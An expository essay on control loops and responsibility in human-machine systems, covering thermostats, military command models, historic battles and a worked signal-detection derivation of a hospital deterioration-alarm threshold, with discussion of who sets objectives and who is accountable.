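# Who Sets Objectives and Bears Responsibility in Human-Machine Control Systems

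## What does a control loop contain, and what does it take as given?

A control system keeps a quantity or state close to a desired value. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and an autopilot for the heading of an aircraft. In many control systems, a computer monitors and calculates, while a person gives it instructions, reads its output and sometimes overrules it. Engineers model all of these systems as control loops, which are repeating cycles in which a system measures a state, compares it with the desired state and acts to reduce the difference. Biologists and military theorists have also borrowed the model.

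A control loop, even a very small one, shows how a system pursues an objective but not who chose the objective, who may change it or who is responsible for the result. People have turned to systems theory, military theory, human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), philosophy and law to answer those questions.

### A thermostat

Take a heated room in winter. A sensor measures the temperature, which engineers write as y. Someone has turned a dial to the temperature they want, and engineers call this the reference value, or set-point, r. The thermostat subtracts the measurement from the reference value to get the error:

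e = r − y

With the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 17, the error e is 3. In the simplest design, the furnace starts when e rises above half a degree and stops when e falls below minus half a degree. While the furnace runs, heat enters the room faster than it leaks out, so the temperature climbs past 20 to 20.5. The furnace then stops, the room cools, and at 19.5 the furnace starts again. The half-degree margin keeps it from switching on and off every few seconds. A finer controller replaces the switch with a rule such as u = K × e, where u is the heat output and K is a constant, so that a larger error brings more heat.

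Both designs use feedback. The action changes the room, which changes the next measurement, which in turn changes the next action. A furnace controlled only by a timer has no such loop and would burn as long on a mild night as on a freezing one.

Engineers usually judge a loop by its error. They might take the average size of e over a day, or the share of the day that the room spends within half a degree of the dial. Now put the same equipment in two identical rooms, with one dial at 16 and the other at 20, and suppose the furnaces are strong enough for either. One room moves between 15.5 and 16.5 degrees, the other between 19.5 and 20.5. The largest error is half a degree in both. This is no accident of the numbers. Add 4 to the reference value and 4 to the measurement, and the error does not change:

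(r + 4) − (y + 4) = r − y

Any score that uses only e will therefore be the same for both rooms. It cannot show that 16 degrees is too cold for a newborn, that 20 is too warm for a wine cellar, or whether the tenant or the landlord should control the dial.

The two rooms do differ in fuel use, because the warmer one burns more. If it is 5 degrees outside and heat leaks out in proportion to the difference in temperature, the room at 20 needs over a third more heat than the room at 16 (15 units against 11). But if the score also penalises fuel use, colder settings always score better, down to the outside temperature, where the error is zero and the furnace never runs. For a warmer setting to score better, somebody has to put a value on warmth, and that value can't be read from a thermometer.

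The dial setting is one of several things that come from outside the loop. Someone decided to measure temperature, though the people in the room probably care about comfort, which also depends on humidity, draughts, light and clothing. A designer who wanted to control comfort could combine several physical readings, watch for sweating and chattering teeth, or let people report how they feel. Each method gives a different y, and so a different error for the furnace to correct. Someone also chose the half-degree margin, and chose to heat the air when closing a window might have been enough. If two people share the room and disagree about the temperature, they have to resolve that themselves before the thermostat has a target to follow.

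### Military command as a loop

In 1981 J. S. Lawson, of the US Naval Electronic Systems Command, published a model that treats military command as a loop of the same kind, with five functions: sense, process, compare, decide and act. *Combat Operations C3I*, Orr's study of command, control, communications and intelligence, describes each function. Sensing covers everything that gathers data, such as radar sites, forward observers and reconnaissance photographs. Processing draws meaning from the data, sometimes with help from other sources, such as an intelligence analysis of the patterns that identify a divisional headquarters. It produces reports on events and on the status of forces. Comparing sets these reports against a desired state. Deciding means choosing how to move the actual state towards the desired one, and acting carries out the decision.

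A commander might have orders to keep hostile ships out of a strait. A radar picks up an echo, which the staff match with an intelligence report and conclude is an enemy destroyer. The commander compares this with the desired state, a strait free of hostile ships, and sends aircraft. The next radar sweep shows whether the ship has turned back. Lawson's loop includes all of these steps, but not the order to keep hostile ships out. Orr attributes the desired state to "some external source" and does not identify that source.

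Builder, Bankes and Nordin (1999), in *Command Concepts*, a study for the research institute RAND, reproduce Lawson's diagram and observe that it would fit a thermostat or an industrial control system just as well. They mean this partly as a criticism, because they think the model misses much of what commanders do, but the comparison is accurate. Lawson's "desired state" plays the same role as the temperature set on a thermostat, so the argument about the two rooms applies here too. If the desired state is to hold a particular strait, a headquarters that holds it very efficiently has a small error, even if it is the wrong strait.

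Even the disputes among people who work with such models tend to be about how to close the gap between the actual and desired states. Lawson wanted forecasts to enter his loop only at the decision step because he feared that using them elsewhere would make the system unstable. Orr doubted that this safeguard was practical, arguing that where forces might be later can matter more than where they are now. Whoever is right about the engineering, someone else must still tell the commander what the forces are for.

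*Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, teaches a better-known relative of Lawson's model, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd devised. Its four steps don't include a desired state. The chapter introduces one separately, when it describes the overall view commanders use to gauge how far the actual situation is from the end state they want. Within the loop, the doctrine values speed, because the side that completes it faster gains an advantage that grows with every cycle. Speed relative to an enemy is a more demanding measure than the size of an error, but neither measure shows whether the aim is sensible, and one of two equally fast staffs may be pursuing a disastrous one. The chapter does ask for "meaningful action" as well as rapid action, but measuring speed doesn't show which actions are meaningful.

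### Loops above loops

Engineers say that the desired state comes from another loop. In hierarchical control, designers stack loops so that each receives its reference value from the loop above and sends its results back up. At home, a programmable timer may set the thermostat to 16 degrees at night and 20 during the day. In an office block, a program that keeps the month's energy use within a budget may set the timers, and the finance department sets the budget. The upper loops run more slowly than the lower ones. The thermostat acts within minutes, while the timer works by the day and the budget by the month. Factories are arranged the same way, with loops that move valves at the bottom, supervisory computers above them and production schedules near the top.

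In armies, too, higher levels set the desired state for lower ones. Orr's own model drops Lawson's box for the desired state and adds links to higher and lower levels of command. At the lowest level, acting is physical, as when a pilot destroys a bridge. Higher up, it mostly means sending orders, so a general's action becomes a colonel's desired state. Marine Corps doctrine likewise describes many loops running at once, at different speeds, as commanders act at their own levels.

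In a hierarchy, every loop below the top gets its reference value from a higher loop. A room is kept at 20 degrees, for example, because a timer set that target. An investigator can trace reference values upward in this way if somebody kept records. But the number of levels is finite, and the top loop has no loop above it, so its reference value must come from something outside the model.

Letting the bottom of the hierarchy influence the top still leaves someone to set an objective. Suppose the office workers complain of the cold and the finance department raises the energy budget in response. The number of complaints is now another measurement, and someone has to decide how many are too many.

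People at the lower levels of a control hierarchy can set part of the objective themselves. *Command and Control Theory* contrasts detailed orders, which leave subordinates almost nothing to decide, with orders that convey the purpose of a mission and let subordinates work out the rest. A captain who receives the second kind of order decides part of the desired state. The objective then originates at several levels, and an outsider may find it hard to tell who set which part.

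### An alarm on a hospital ward

A hospital ward might have an alarm for patients whose condition is getting worse. A program collects each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and a few other measurements, and combines them into a score from 0 to 20, with higher scores for sicker patients. When a score reaches 7, the program warns a nurse. The nurse decides whether to examine the patient, call a doctor or finish another task first.

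In Lawson's terms, the monitors sense, the program processes and compares, and the nurse decides and acts. The threshold of 7 comes from outside the loop, like the number on the dial, but it is a limit rather than a target. The staff want a patient who is not deteriorating, and the threshold marks how far a patient may drift from that before the program calls a person. The objective is broader than both the threshold and the desired state. An objective is what people want a system to achieve, including how they weigh its possible errors against each other, which here are missed patients and needless warnings.

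Suppose that one night a patient's score climbs from 3 to 6 and stays there. No warning goes out. The nurse is busy with an emergency two rooms away, and by morning the patient is in intensive care. The program has worked exactly as its designers intended. To understand what happened, we have to ask who set the objective, who was in command and who answers for the outcome, and these may well be different people. A committee of doctors and managers may have chosen the warning threshold of 7 a year earlier, or the manufacturer may have supplied it as a default. The senior nurse on duty was in command, in the sense that she decided what the ward's staff should try to achieve that night and could start, change or end the means of achieving it, for instance by ordering hourly checks by hand. Those who must answer for the outcome could include whoever set the threshold, the senior nurse, or the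 hospital as a whole.

Military tradition deliberately gives two of these roles, command and accountability, to the same person. The US Department of Defense defines command as authority vested in an individual, and Builder and colleagues cite the military writer Kenneth Allard, who infers that a commander is "legally and professionally accountable for everything those forces do or fail to do". The objective is still a separate matter. Orr points out that the official definition of command and control mentions the accomplishment of a mission without fully specifying what the commander is trying to get the forces to do. Hospitals have no rule this broad, and their staff need terms that distinguish the roles more precisely.

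Ability means having the skill, information, time and means to do a task. The nurse had the skill to recognise a deteriorating patient that night, but she was handling an emergency and received no warning, so she lacked the time and information. Authority is what a person or machine may do or decide. The program may send a warning but not order a drug, and the nurse may call a doctor at any hour. Change authority is permission to change how control is divided between person and machine. On this ward, only the senior nurse may switch off the alarm and return to checks by hand.

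In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the work. The ward fits this only in part, because the program monitors continuously but a nurse gives all the treatment, and she did not choose the threshold. A pump that automatically adjusted a patient's drug dose towards a blood pressure a nurse had entered would fit fully.

Responsibility has several meanings, and arguments about automation often go wrong because the speakers have different ones in mind. The night on the ward separates them:

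| Term | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | The duties that come with a position | The nurse's post includes looking after every patient assigned to her. |
| Causal responsibility | How far someone's actions actually affected an outcome | The nurse's absence from the bedside mattered. So did the choice of 7, since a threshold of 6 would have produced a warning. |
| Moral responsibility | Whether someone deserves praise or blame, given what they knew and could do | The nurse did not know about the rising score and had good reason to be elsewhere, so it is hard to blame her. |
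| Legal responsibility, or liability | Exposure to legal penalty or to a duty to compensate | The hospital may owe the patient compensation, depending on the law where it stands. |
| Accountability | The obligation to explain and answer for an outcome to someone entitled to ask | The ward manager may have to explain the night to an inquiry, although she was at home asleep. |

The program was also one of the causes of what happened. But it holds no post, no inquiry can call it to explain itself, and no court can make it pay, so those responsibilities fall on a person or an organisation, or on nobody.

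## Where do a control system's objectives come from?

In a hierarchy of control loops, the top reference value comes from outside the model. Systems theorists disagree about its source. Some add a higher system whose members decide the purpose of the one below. Geoffrey Vickers, an English lawyer and administrator, thought that people's standards develop from their own earlier judgements. Some designers want the system's description to include the person who sets its goal.

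An inquiry into the night on the ward would be a hard test of any of these ideas, because the investigators would want to find a person who had the right to choose the objective. If a theory only traces the objective to another level, they would still have to ask who had the right to choose it at that level.

### The metasystem

*A Metasystem Approach to Organizational Decision-Making* (Kickert and van Gigch, 1979) treats an organisation as a control system and adds a second level, the metasystem, for decisions about decision-making. People at this level decide how the organisation will reach its decisions and what its objectives are.

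The two kinds of decision are easy to confuse. Van Gigch's 1991 chapter *A Metasystem Approach to Organizational Decision Making* cites Kickert's study of the *numerus fixus*, the cap that Dutch universities put on the number of students in a course. The study's title separates "substantive" from "structural" decision-making. Deciding whether to admit 200 or 250 medical students would be substantive, while deciding whether the faculty, the university or a ministry picks the number would be structural. The structural decision may well settle the number in advance, if everyone knows that the faculty wants 200 and the ministry 250.

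People who design human-machine systems use "metasystem" more broadly, to mean everyone and everything outside the running system that shapes it, including the engineers, their test equipment and the people who evaluate the system after an accident. These people do most of their work before or after the system runs. Their work forms a slow feedback loop, because the lessons of one accident go into the next design. On the ward, the metasystem would include the committee that approved the threshold of 7, the manufacturer's engineers and anyone who later investigates what happened that night.

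Beer's *Brain of the Firm*, a 1972 book that applies the study of feedback and control to management, gives a logical reason for having a second level, which is that a system may lack the terms to discuss its own criteria. A thermostat's terms, for example, can't express "too cold for a newborn." The systems theorist Klaus Krippendorff also uses the thermostat in a definition reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem*, placing it in a metasystem of people who can set the temperature they prefer. His other example is chess, whose rules cover how a bishop moves but not why the players obey them. Explaining their obedience requires looking at their motives and the social pressure on them.

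The metasystem improves on an arrow with no source, but it does badly on the investigators' test, for a reason Beer himself gives. In a note to his definition, he warns that a metasystem is of a higher logical order than the system below it, but not necessarily higher in command. His example is a school timetable, which is metasystemic to the timetable of a single class. Only someone working on the whole school's timetable can see that two classes want the laboratory on Tuesday morning, and that person may be the most junior teacher on the staff. Working in the metasystem means dealing with questions of this kind, but the right to settle them has to come from elsewhere, in this case from the head teacher. By the same reasoning, an engineer who typed a default of 7 into the alarm's software did the metasystem's work for the ward, although nobody at the hospital had appointed her.

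The metasystem need not consist of people. Principia Cybernetica Web also quotes Edward de Bono, the writer on thinking, whose first example is a small child poking scissors into an electric socket. The child's carer, a person with an accepted right to decide, stands outside the child's game and overrides it. De Bono also counts taboos, religions and moral ideas as metasystems, along with the story a psychoanalyst tells a patient about his mother. These may well guide what people do, but they cannot be held accountable for it.

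The same logic extends beyond two levels. The hospital board may have set up the committee under rules from a health ministry, which answers to a parliament. *Metacybernetics* (2021) makes these levels explicit, defining higher orders of cybernetics through a hierarchy of metasystems. An investigator who traces objectives up through the levels will stop somewhere, usually at an office whose right to decide most people accept. The investigator can stop there because of that acceptance, which is a matter of politics and law and does not appear in any diagram of the levels.

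A defender of the metasystem can answer that Kickert and van Gigch offered a framework for analysis and never claimed to appoint anyone to set objectives. An investigator can use the framework to work out which job to look for, and finding that nobody at the hospital did that job is useful. Some versions of the metasystem also include people. In *Third order cybernetics*, an online paper on how systems change their rules, the metasystem contains actors who define or change the roles and rules of the system below.

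The same paper observes that a metasystem can be temporary. People can create it when the system below is due for a change, and afterwards only its definition has to be kept. Many hospital committees work this way. The members meet four times, agree on 7 and return to their other work. The 7 then stays in the software for years, with nobody assigned to reconsider it.

### Vickers's appreciative system

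Vickers worked on the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, before he wrote *The Art of Judgment* (1965), a study of how people make policy. He thought the control loop misdescribes policy-makers' work by making them look like goal-seekers. A goal is something a person can reach and be done with, such as catching a train. Most of what people and institutions care about has no such end point. A hospital has to keep trying to stay solvent, keep its nurses and keep its patients' trust, year after year. Vickers called this maintaining relations over time and saw goals as occasional episodes within it.

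To maintain a relation, people need a standard of what is acceptable. Vickers calls the source of these standards the appreciative system, which is a person's or group's settled readiness to notice some things rather than others and to judge them in certain ways. Appreciation combines judgements of fact and judgements of value, which depend on each other. For example, nurses record a patient's breathing rate because they think it matters, and they think it matters partly because they have seen what happens to patients who breathe too fast. A further kind of judgement concerns how to respond.

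In Vickers's account, comparing a situation with a standard can change the standard, whereas a thermostat's setting stays the same however often the thermostat compares it with the room temperature. After the night on the ward, for example, the staff might begin to treat a score that stays at 6 for hours as a danger sign, because they judged that case and disliked the result. Their objective would have changed to include how long a score has been high as well as how high it is, even though no committee had met and the threshold in the software was still 7.

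The current standard comes from past judgements, which came from earlier ones, going back through things that happened to people. This explains the standard without an endless stack of levels. An investigator could trace much of this history through meeting minutes, training manuals and people's memories.

Vickers's theory also puts people at the centre. The doctors, the nurses and the finance department each have an appreciative system, and they may appreciate the same night differently. The finance director may conclude that the ward is one nurse short, and a doctor that the threshold is too high. The theory can explain how each of them reached that view, but it doesn't establish whose view should prevail. It also describes how standards can decline as easily as they improve. If nurses hear too many needless warnings and gradually come to see an unanswered alarm as normal, their standard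 has changed by the same process, though nobody had the right to change it or knew that it was changing.

Vickers's defenders reply, with good reason, that he wrote about people who already held office, so he could take their right to decide for granted. That right is also itself a relation that people have to maintain. If a hospital board makes enough bad judgements, its staff will work around it and the public will want it replaced. On this view, people appreciate and revise authority as they do other relations, so it needs no separate theory.

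That is probably how authority works over ten years, but it is much less help in deciding who could have changed the threshold on a particular day. A board can keep its formal powers long after the staff have lost confidence in it, and that loss doesn't entitle any one of them to change the threshold.

### Putting the goal-setter in the description

Dubberly and Pangaro (2019), in *Cybernetics and Design*, write that feedback measures the difference from a goal, and ask where the goal comes from, who sets it, and who controls the system itself. They come to these questions from their own work as designers. They accept, as a first approximation, that design is a feedback loop in which the designer makes something, compares it with the goal and tries again. But outside design schools, clients rarely arrive with a clear goal, and designers often discover that they need a different goal by trying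 to reach the one they have. For example, a hospital may ask for an alarm that misses nobody, then learn from a week with a prototype that it also wanted nurses to have time to talk to patients.

Their answer draws on second-order cybernetics. Cybernetics studies how systems use feedback to pursue goals, and its second-order form also studies the people observing those systems. Anyone who describes a system chooses its boundary, variables and purpose, and the description has to include that person and the reasons for those choices. A diagram of the ward's alarm would then show the engineers and the committee as well as the monitors and the nurse, and what each of these people was trying to protect.

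This matters most for what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called wicked problems, in which people disagree about what the problem is. Every description of such a problem includes some facts and leaves out others, and the describer's values guide the selection. Dubberly and Pangaro conclude that people should examine, criticise and improve goals through conversation, in which they state their values, argue for them, and discuss what to keep as well as what to change. Ranulph Glanville, the architect and cyberneticist whose ideas they otherwise develop, insisted that design knowledge is tacit, meaning that designers have it but can't spell it out. Dubberly and Pangaro reply that a person who works alone may be able to rely on tacit knowledge, but a team building a large system has to make its goals explicit. They are surely right in the case of an alarm, because a nurse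 can't object to a goal that exists only as an engineer's sense of what is reasonable.

The approach requires designers to take responsibility for their viewpoint and set out their rationale. But a duty to explain a choice doesn't include the right to make it. The manufacturer's designer could explain the threshold perfectly and still have no business choosing it for this hospital. Conversation is also meant to produce agreement, and sometimes it doesn't. If the nurses want fewer warnings and the doctors want more, someone has to end the discussion. Someone must also have decided beforehand whom to invite, and the patients with the most at stake may be unconscious and unable to take part.

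Dubberly and Pangaro could answer that when someone uses a right to decide without any conversation, nobody has examined the resulting goals. That's true, and it is a good reason to hold the conversation first. They also mention an overarching conversation in which people design the other conversations. The participants could use it to agree on who has the last word. But a conversation about how to hold conversations is very close to decision-making about decision-making, which is the metasystem's role.

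*Third order cybernetics* raises a different objection. It argues that a system does not change itself, because the idea of a system makes no sense if its rules are part of what it may alter. It therefore places the people who change the rules in a separate metasystem. This separation is convenient for an inquiry. If the tenant is part of the heating system, then turning the dial is something the system does, and it is harder to say that the heating worked properly but the tenant chose badly. The separation is also compatible with what Dubberly and Pangaro get right, since a hospital can record who set the goals and why, whether or not it counts those people as part of the system.

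Their most practical suggestion is second-order design, their term for making things that other people can go on designing. They cite the 1967 signs at Schiphol Airport, whose designers left a system that others could extend. An alarm manufacturer could similarly let each hospital set the threshold. That would move the choice closer to people who know the patients, though those people would also need to know what they were choosing.

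### Deriving the alarm threshold

A threshold is a technical setting that also contains a judgement about which errors are worse. Signal detection theory, a standard method for telling a signal from background noise, can separate that judgement from the facts. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies the theory to a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. The same mathematics fits a program that sorts patients.

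| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | A patient's score, rescaled so that stable patients average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 |
| d′ | How far the average deteriorating patient lies above the average stable one, in standard deviations |
| P | The share of patients who are deteriorating |
| V_TP | The value of a warning about a deteriorating patient (a true positive) |
| V_FN | The value of silence about a deteriorating patient (a false negative, or miss) |
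| V_FP | The value of a warning about a stable patient (a false positive, or needless warning) |
| V_TN | The value of silence about a stable patient (a true negative) |

Let p be the probability that a patient with a certain score is deteriorating. On average, a warning is worth p × V_TP + (1 − p) × V_FP, and silence is worth p × V_FN + (1 − p) × V_TN. The program should warn when the warning is worth more. Rearranging gives:

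p / (1 − p) > (V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)

The left side is the odds that the patient is deteriorating. On the right, the numerator is how much worse a needless warning is than silence, and the denominator is how much worse it is to miss a deterioration than to warn of it.

Before anyone looks at the score, the odds are P / (1 − P). By Bayes' rule, the score multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio L(x), which is how many times more common that score is among deteriorating patients than among stable ones. The program should therefore warn when L(x) is greater than a criterion called beta:

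β = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then L(x) = exp(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms turns the rule into a threshold on the score:

x > ln(β) / d′ + d′/2

Douer and Meyer measure from the midpoint between the two curves, so their version omits the final d′/2.

Suppose stable patients on the ward average 3 points on the alarm's scale and deteriorating patients average 7, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Then d′ = (7 − 3) / 2 = 2. Suppose also that a fifth of the patients are deteriorating, so P = 0.2 and (1 − P) / P = 4.

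If a miss and a needless warning are equally bad, β = 4. Its logarithm is 1.386, and the threshold is 1.386/2 + 1, or about 1.69. If a miss is five times as bad, β = 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. Its logarithm is −0.223, and the threshold drops to about 0.89. On the ward's scale, these thresholds are 6.4 and 4.8 points. Since scores are whole numbers, the program would warn at 7 or above in the first case and at 5 or above in the second. The patient who stayed at 6 all night would trigger a warning only in the second case.

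For 1,000 patients, 200 of them deteriorating, the bell curves give these results:

| | Threshold 1.69 | Threshold 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients caught | 124 (62%) | 173 (87%) |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 76 | 27 |
| Needless warnings | 36 (4.5%) | 150 (19%) |
| Total cost if both errors count as 1 | 112 | 177 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 5 | 416 | 285 |

Each threshold is better under its own weighting of misses and needless warnings. The lower one catches 49 more patients but gives 114 more needless warnings, so between these two settings, it is better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless warning. The hospital could estimate P and d′ very precisely from ten years of records, but those records still wouldn't establish how much worse a miss is than a needless warning.

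Some of the apparent facts also depend on choices. Someone has to define deterioration before counting deteriorating patients, and P will be far smaller if deterioration means a cardiac arrest than if it means any unplanned call to a doctor. The formula also treats every needless warning as equally harmful. The thirtieth needless warning of the night may do more harm than the first, because by then the nurses have stopped hurrying.

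### Who chose the costs?

Douer and Meyer note that the values in the formula may belong to the system's designers, its operators or the organisation that uses it. They add that designers and operators may disagree.

The hospital's committee may have chosen them. Its members know how sick their patients are and how many nurses work at night, and the hospital gave them the job. But they probably argued about the number 7, which combines the relative harm of misses and needless warnings with P and d′. If a doctor wanted 5, the others could not tell whether that doctor thought misses were terrible or thought the ward had many deteriorating patients. If the committee had written down that a miss is as bad as five needless warnings, the nurses could have challenged that ratio and a statistician could have checked the rest.

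If the manufacturer supplied the threshold of 7, every ward that buys the alarm gets the same number. On the ward in the example, a patient with a score of 6 has about a 40% chance of deteriorating, so staying silent at 6 makes sense only if a miss is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a needless warning. On a quieter ward, where only 5% of patients are deteriorating and everything else is the same, 7 is the best threshold only if a miss is between about 2.6 and 7 times as bad. The manufacturer therefore can't have chosen well for both wards, however bad it judged a miss to be compared with a needless warning.

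A nurse applies her own weighting when she decides how fast to respond to a warning, but this mostly helps when she thinks the program warns too readily, because she can leave some warnings until later. When she thinks it warns too rarely, she has to go round the beds to find the patients it missed.

It is also possible that nobody chose how to weigh misses against needless warnings. An engineer may have set the program to be right as often as possible, which minimises the total number of errors and so treats a miss and a needless warning as equally bad. The engineer may never have thought about how much harm a miss does. In the example, the higher threshold is right about 89% of the time and the lower one about 82%, but the higher one misses nearly three times as many deteriorating patients. The committee may have approved the higher threshold because of the 89%, and the nurses may have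 assumed that the committee had considered the balance between the two errors. Investigators could work out the weighting from the threshold and still find nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer who had ever thought the two errors were equally bad.

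## How does command differ from control?

The ward's alarm can keep measuring, comparing and warning for years without anyone reconsidering its purpose. These activities are control, and they do not require anyone to be in command. Military researchers have had the most reason to separate command from control, because armed forces usually treat "command and control" as a single subject.

### The commander who only reacts

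Builder and colleagues argue that models taken from control theory, including Lawson's loop and SHOR (stimulus, hypothesis, option, response), describe control well but command badly. J. G. Wohl published SHOR in 1981 for the US Air Force's tactical command. In this model, a radar might pick up an echo (the stimulus). The staff consider what it might be, perhaps a destroyer or a fishing boat (the hypotheses), and what they could do about it, perhaps send aircraft or wait (the options). Then they act (the response). Wohl drew on psychology as well as engineering, and his model allows for people who are unsure what they are looking at. But like Lawson's loop, it begins only when a signal arrives.

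A commander who only reacts can't know in advance which signal will matter, so he needs all of them as fast as possible. Builder and colleagues think this view of command encourages armed forces to buy ever more communications and computing power, even when commanders can no longer digest what they already receive. They also object that the models make commanders interchangeable, since the decision step works the same way whoever performs it. The diagrams show the routes messages take but not what the messages should contain.

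Their alternative starts from what they call a command concept, a vision the commander forms beforehand of how an operation could and should go. A good one covers what the commander wants to achieve, what the enemy is trying to do, which signs would show that the plan is failing, and what to do if it fails. Everyone knows from the concept which information to look for. A senior nurse has a small command concept if she starts the night expecting the patient in bed 4 to worsen after surgery, asks to hear at once if his breathing changes, and has already decided which doctor to call.

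They therefore hypothesize that if the concept is sound and the subordinates have understood it, the commander could leave before the battle began without changing the result. The essential messages would be those that pass the concept down and those that warn the commander that it is wrong. All others would probably be superfluous, or even harmful if they distracted people. Heavy message traffic during a battle would then be a sign that the concept had failed.

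### Six battles

Builder and colleagues tested the idea on Sedan (1940), Midway (1942), Market-Garden (1944), Inchon (1950), Ia Drang (1965) and Desert Storm (1991). They wanted modern battles, a mixture of land, sea and air, and enough published history to work from. They admit they also chose battles they wanted to learn more about. For each battle they wrote an "ideal" command concept, stating what the commander would have had to tell his subordinates beforehand for them to do their jobs without hearing from him again. Where the commander had left no such statement, they inferred it from histories of the battle.

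The strongest example Builder and colleagues give is the Battle of Midway. American codebreakers had worked out that a Japanese fleet would attack the island in early June 1942, and Admiral Chester Nimitz wrote a plan that gave the enemy's forces, routes and timing in detail. His staff made 86 copies. He sent three aircraft carriers to wait north-east of the island, on the flank of the expected attack, and stayed in Hawaii. The carriers' aircraft sank four Japanese carriers, and the Americans lost one. Nimitz intervened with a correction only once, when a pilot mistook the invasion force for the enemy's main body, and his admirals already knew the pilot was wrong. Builder and colleagues conclude that he could have gone on holiday once the carriers had sailed.

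The plan was certainly good, but the radio silence is weaker evidence than it looks. The carriers kept silent because a transmission would have given away their position, so Nimitz would have heard just as little from them if his plan had been bad. At dawn, a search plane reported where the Japanese carriers were. This report neither passed on Nimitz's concept nor changed it, so it should have been unnecessary according to the bold version of the theory, yet the American pilots could hardly have attacked without it. Luck also helped, in a way that no written concept had provided for. Only six of the 41 torpedo planes that attacked first returned, and none of the 41 hit a ship. But they had drawn the Japanese fighters down to low altitude by the time the American dive-bombers arrived, late and without having coordinated their attacks.

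General Douglas MacArthur did his work as commander of the Inchon landing in the weeks before it, and the hardest part was getting his own side to agree to it. North Korean troops had pushed the American and South Korean forces into a small area around Pusan, in the far south. MacArthur wanted to land well behind the North Koreans, near Seoul, to cut their supply lines and trap their army. The navy and the marines objected that the large landing ships needed 29 feet of water, which the harbour would have on only one day in September. The heads of the army and the navy preferred Kunsan, a hundred miles further south. MacArthur replied that a landing there would be easier but wouldn't cut the supply lines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington authorised Inchon six days before the landing, which succeeded against light resistance while MacArthur watched from a ship.

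In Operation Market-Garden, Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery planned to drop three and a half airborne divisions to seize bridges in the Netherlands, while a column of 20,000 vehicles drove up a single road to join them and cross the Rhine at Arnhem. The plan relied on the Germans being too disorganised to resist. Allied planners discounted warnings that they were not, and the British division at Arnhem landed among two half-strength armoured divisions. Its radios failed, and German patrols cut off its commander, who spent nearly 18 hours hiding in an attic. Allied aircraft kept dropping supplies on ground the Germans had captured. General Dempsey, the army commander who had to decide what to do next, learned how bad things were only on the fifth day. Of the 10,095 men who went in at Arnhem, 2,163 got back across the river.

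Builder and colleagues blame a concept that rested on one untested assumption and gave Dempsey no way to find out that the assumption was false. That seems right, but a control engineer would say much the same, that the control loop had lost its sensor and that people had ignored an error signal while they still had one. So this battle supports the models that Builder and colleagues criticise about as well as it supports their own.

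A more general problem is that Builder and colleagues infer commanders' concepts from battles whose outcomes are already known. Their summary lists General Guderian, the German commander at Sedan, among those who had no clearly expressed concept, while a later chapter gives Sedan as an example of one that was "well-developed and fully articulated." At Ia Drang, in Vietnam, Lieutenant Colonel Harold Moore landed his battalion expecting to hunt a retreating enemy, but a much larger force attacked him. Builder and colleagues count this as a failed concept, then credit him with devising three successful ones under fire within 36 hours. If quick improvisation can also count as having a concept, it is hard to imagine a well-fought battle that would contradict the theory.

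The six cases were chosen only to see whether anything obvious in history refuted the idea. They show that it fits some famous battles and that a commander's ideas can matter more than his equipment. They can't show how often commanders with good concepts win, or that their success comes from reducing the traffic. Someone testing this would have to grade the concepts from documents written before each battle, without knowing who won, and include commanders who had excellent concepts and lost.

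### Putting the plan into the loop

Control theory includes feedforward control, in which a controller acts on a forecast before any error appears. The complaint that the theory allows only for reaction is therefore accurate only for the two diagrams. A heating system with an outdoor sensor can start the furnace as the evening turns cold, before the room cools. Nimitz similarly sent his carriers to wait for a fleet that had not yet arrived.

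Builder and colleagues partly concede this in their last chapter. They say their account need not contradict the cybernetic one, and the two could be joined by extending the models to cover a longer period. In the weeks before a battle, a command system would carry the concept from the commander to the subordinates. During the battle it would carry much less, because people would already know what to do. They doubt that combining the two accounts would have much practical value.

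Bryant (2003), in *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, builds a loop around their idea. He thinks Boyd's OODA loop is out of date as psychology, because people perceive the world by bringing expectations to it. In his version, a commander and staff keep two models. The conceptual model describes how they want the operation to go, as a series of states from the start to the desired end. The situation model describes how things currently are. The staff begin with a plan, and then repeat four steps:

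1. Critique: they ask what, if it turned out to be false, would make the plan unworkable.
2. Explore: they look for evidence on those points, and filter other incoming reports for anything that might matter.
3. Compare: they set the situation model against the conceptual model.
4. Adapt: they ignore the differences, change their methods, or change the goals.

Action continues while these steps are under way. At Market-Garden, a staff working this way would have asked early what would happen if there were tanks at Arnhem, and sent someone to look. Bryant emphasizes evidence against the plan because people tend to seek confirmation, which only gives them reason to carry on as they were.

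This is still a control loop. The thermostat's fixed reference value r has become a planned path r(t), which gives the desired state at each time t, and the staff compare it with the measured state y(t). A control loop can therefore include a commander's foresight, so foresight can't be what separates command from control.

The option to change the goals departs further from how a thermostat works, because a thermostat that can't reach 20 degrees doesn't lower its target to 18. Bryant reserves this option for when the plan's basic assumptions have collapsed and no change of method can achieve the original goals. But he gives the choice to "the decision maker" without saying whose permission that person would need. On the ward, a nurse who can't answer every warning might decide to attend only to patients who score 9 or more. Bryant's loop has a step for this decision, but an inquiry couldn't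 use the loop to determine whether she was entitled to make it.

### Command as human will

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, put the right to act at the centre of their account. In 2002 Pigeau and McCann, in *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, complained that NATO's official definitions were circular, because each used parts of the other. They proposed new ones:

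- Control is "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk".
- Command is "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission".

Control here includes not only feedback but also equipment, standing procedures, military law, rules on when soldiers may fire, and even the chain of command. People need these structures because nobody can solve every problem from scratch. But each structure rules out others that might have suited the situation better, so somebody has to notice when it no longer fits and change it.

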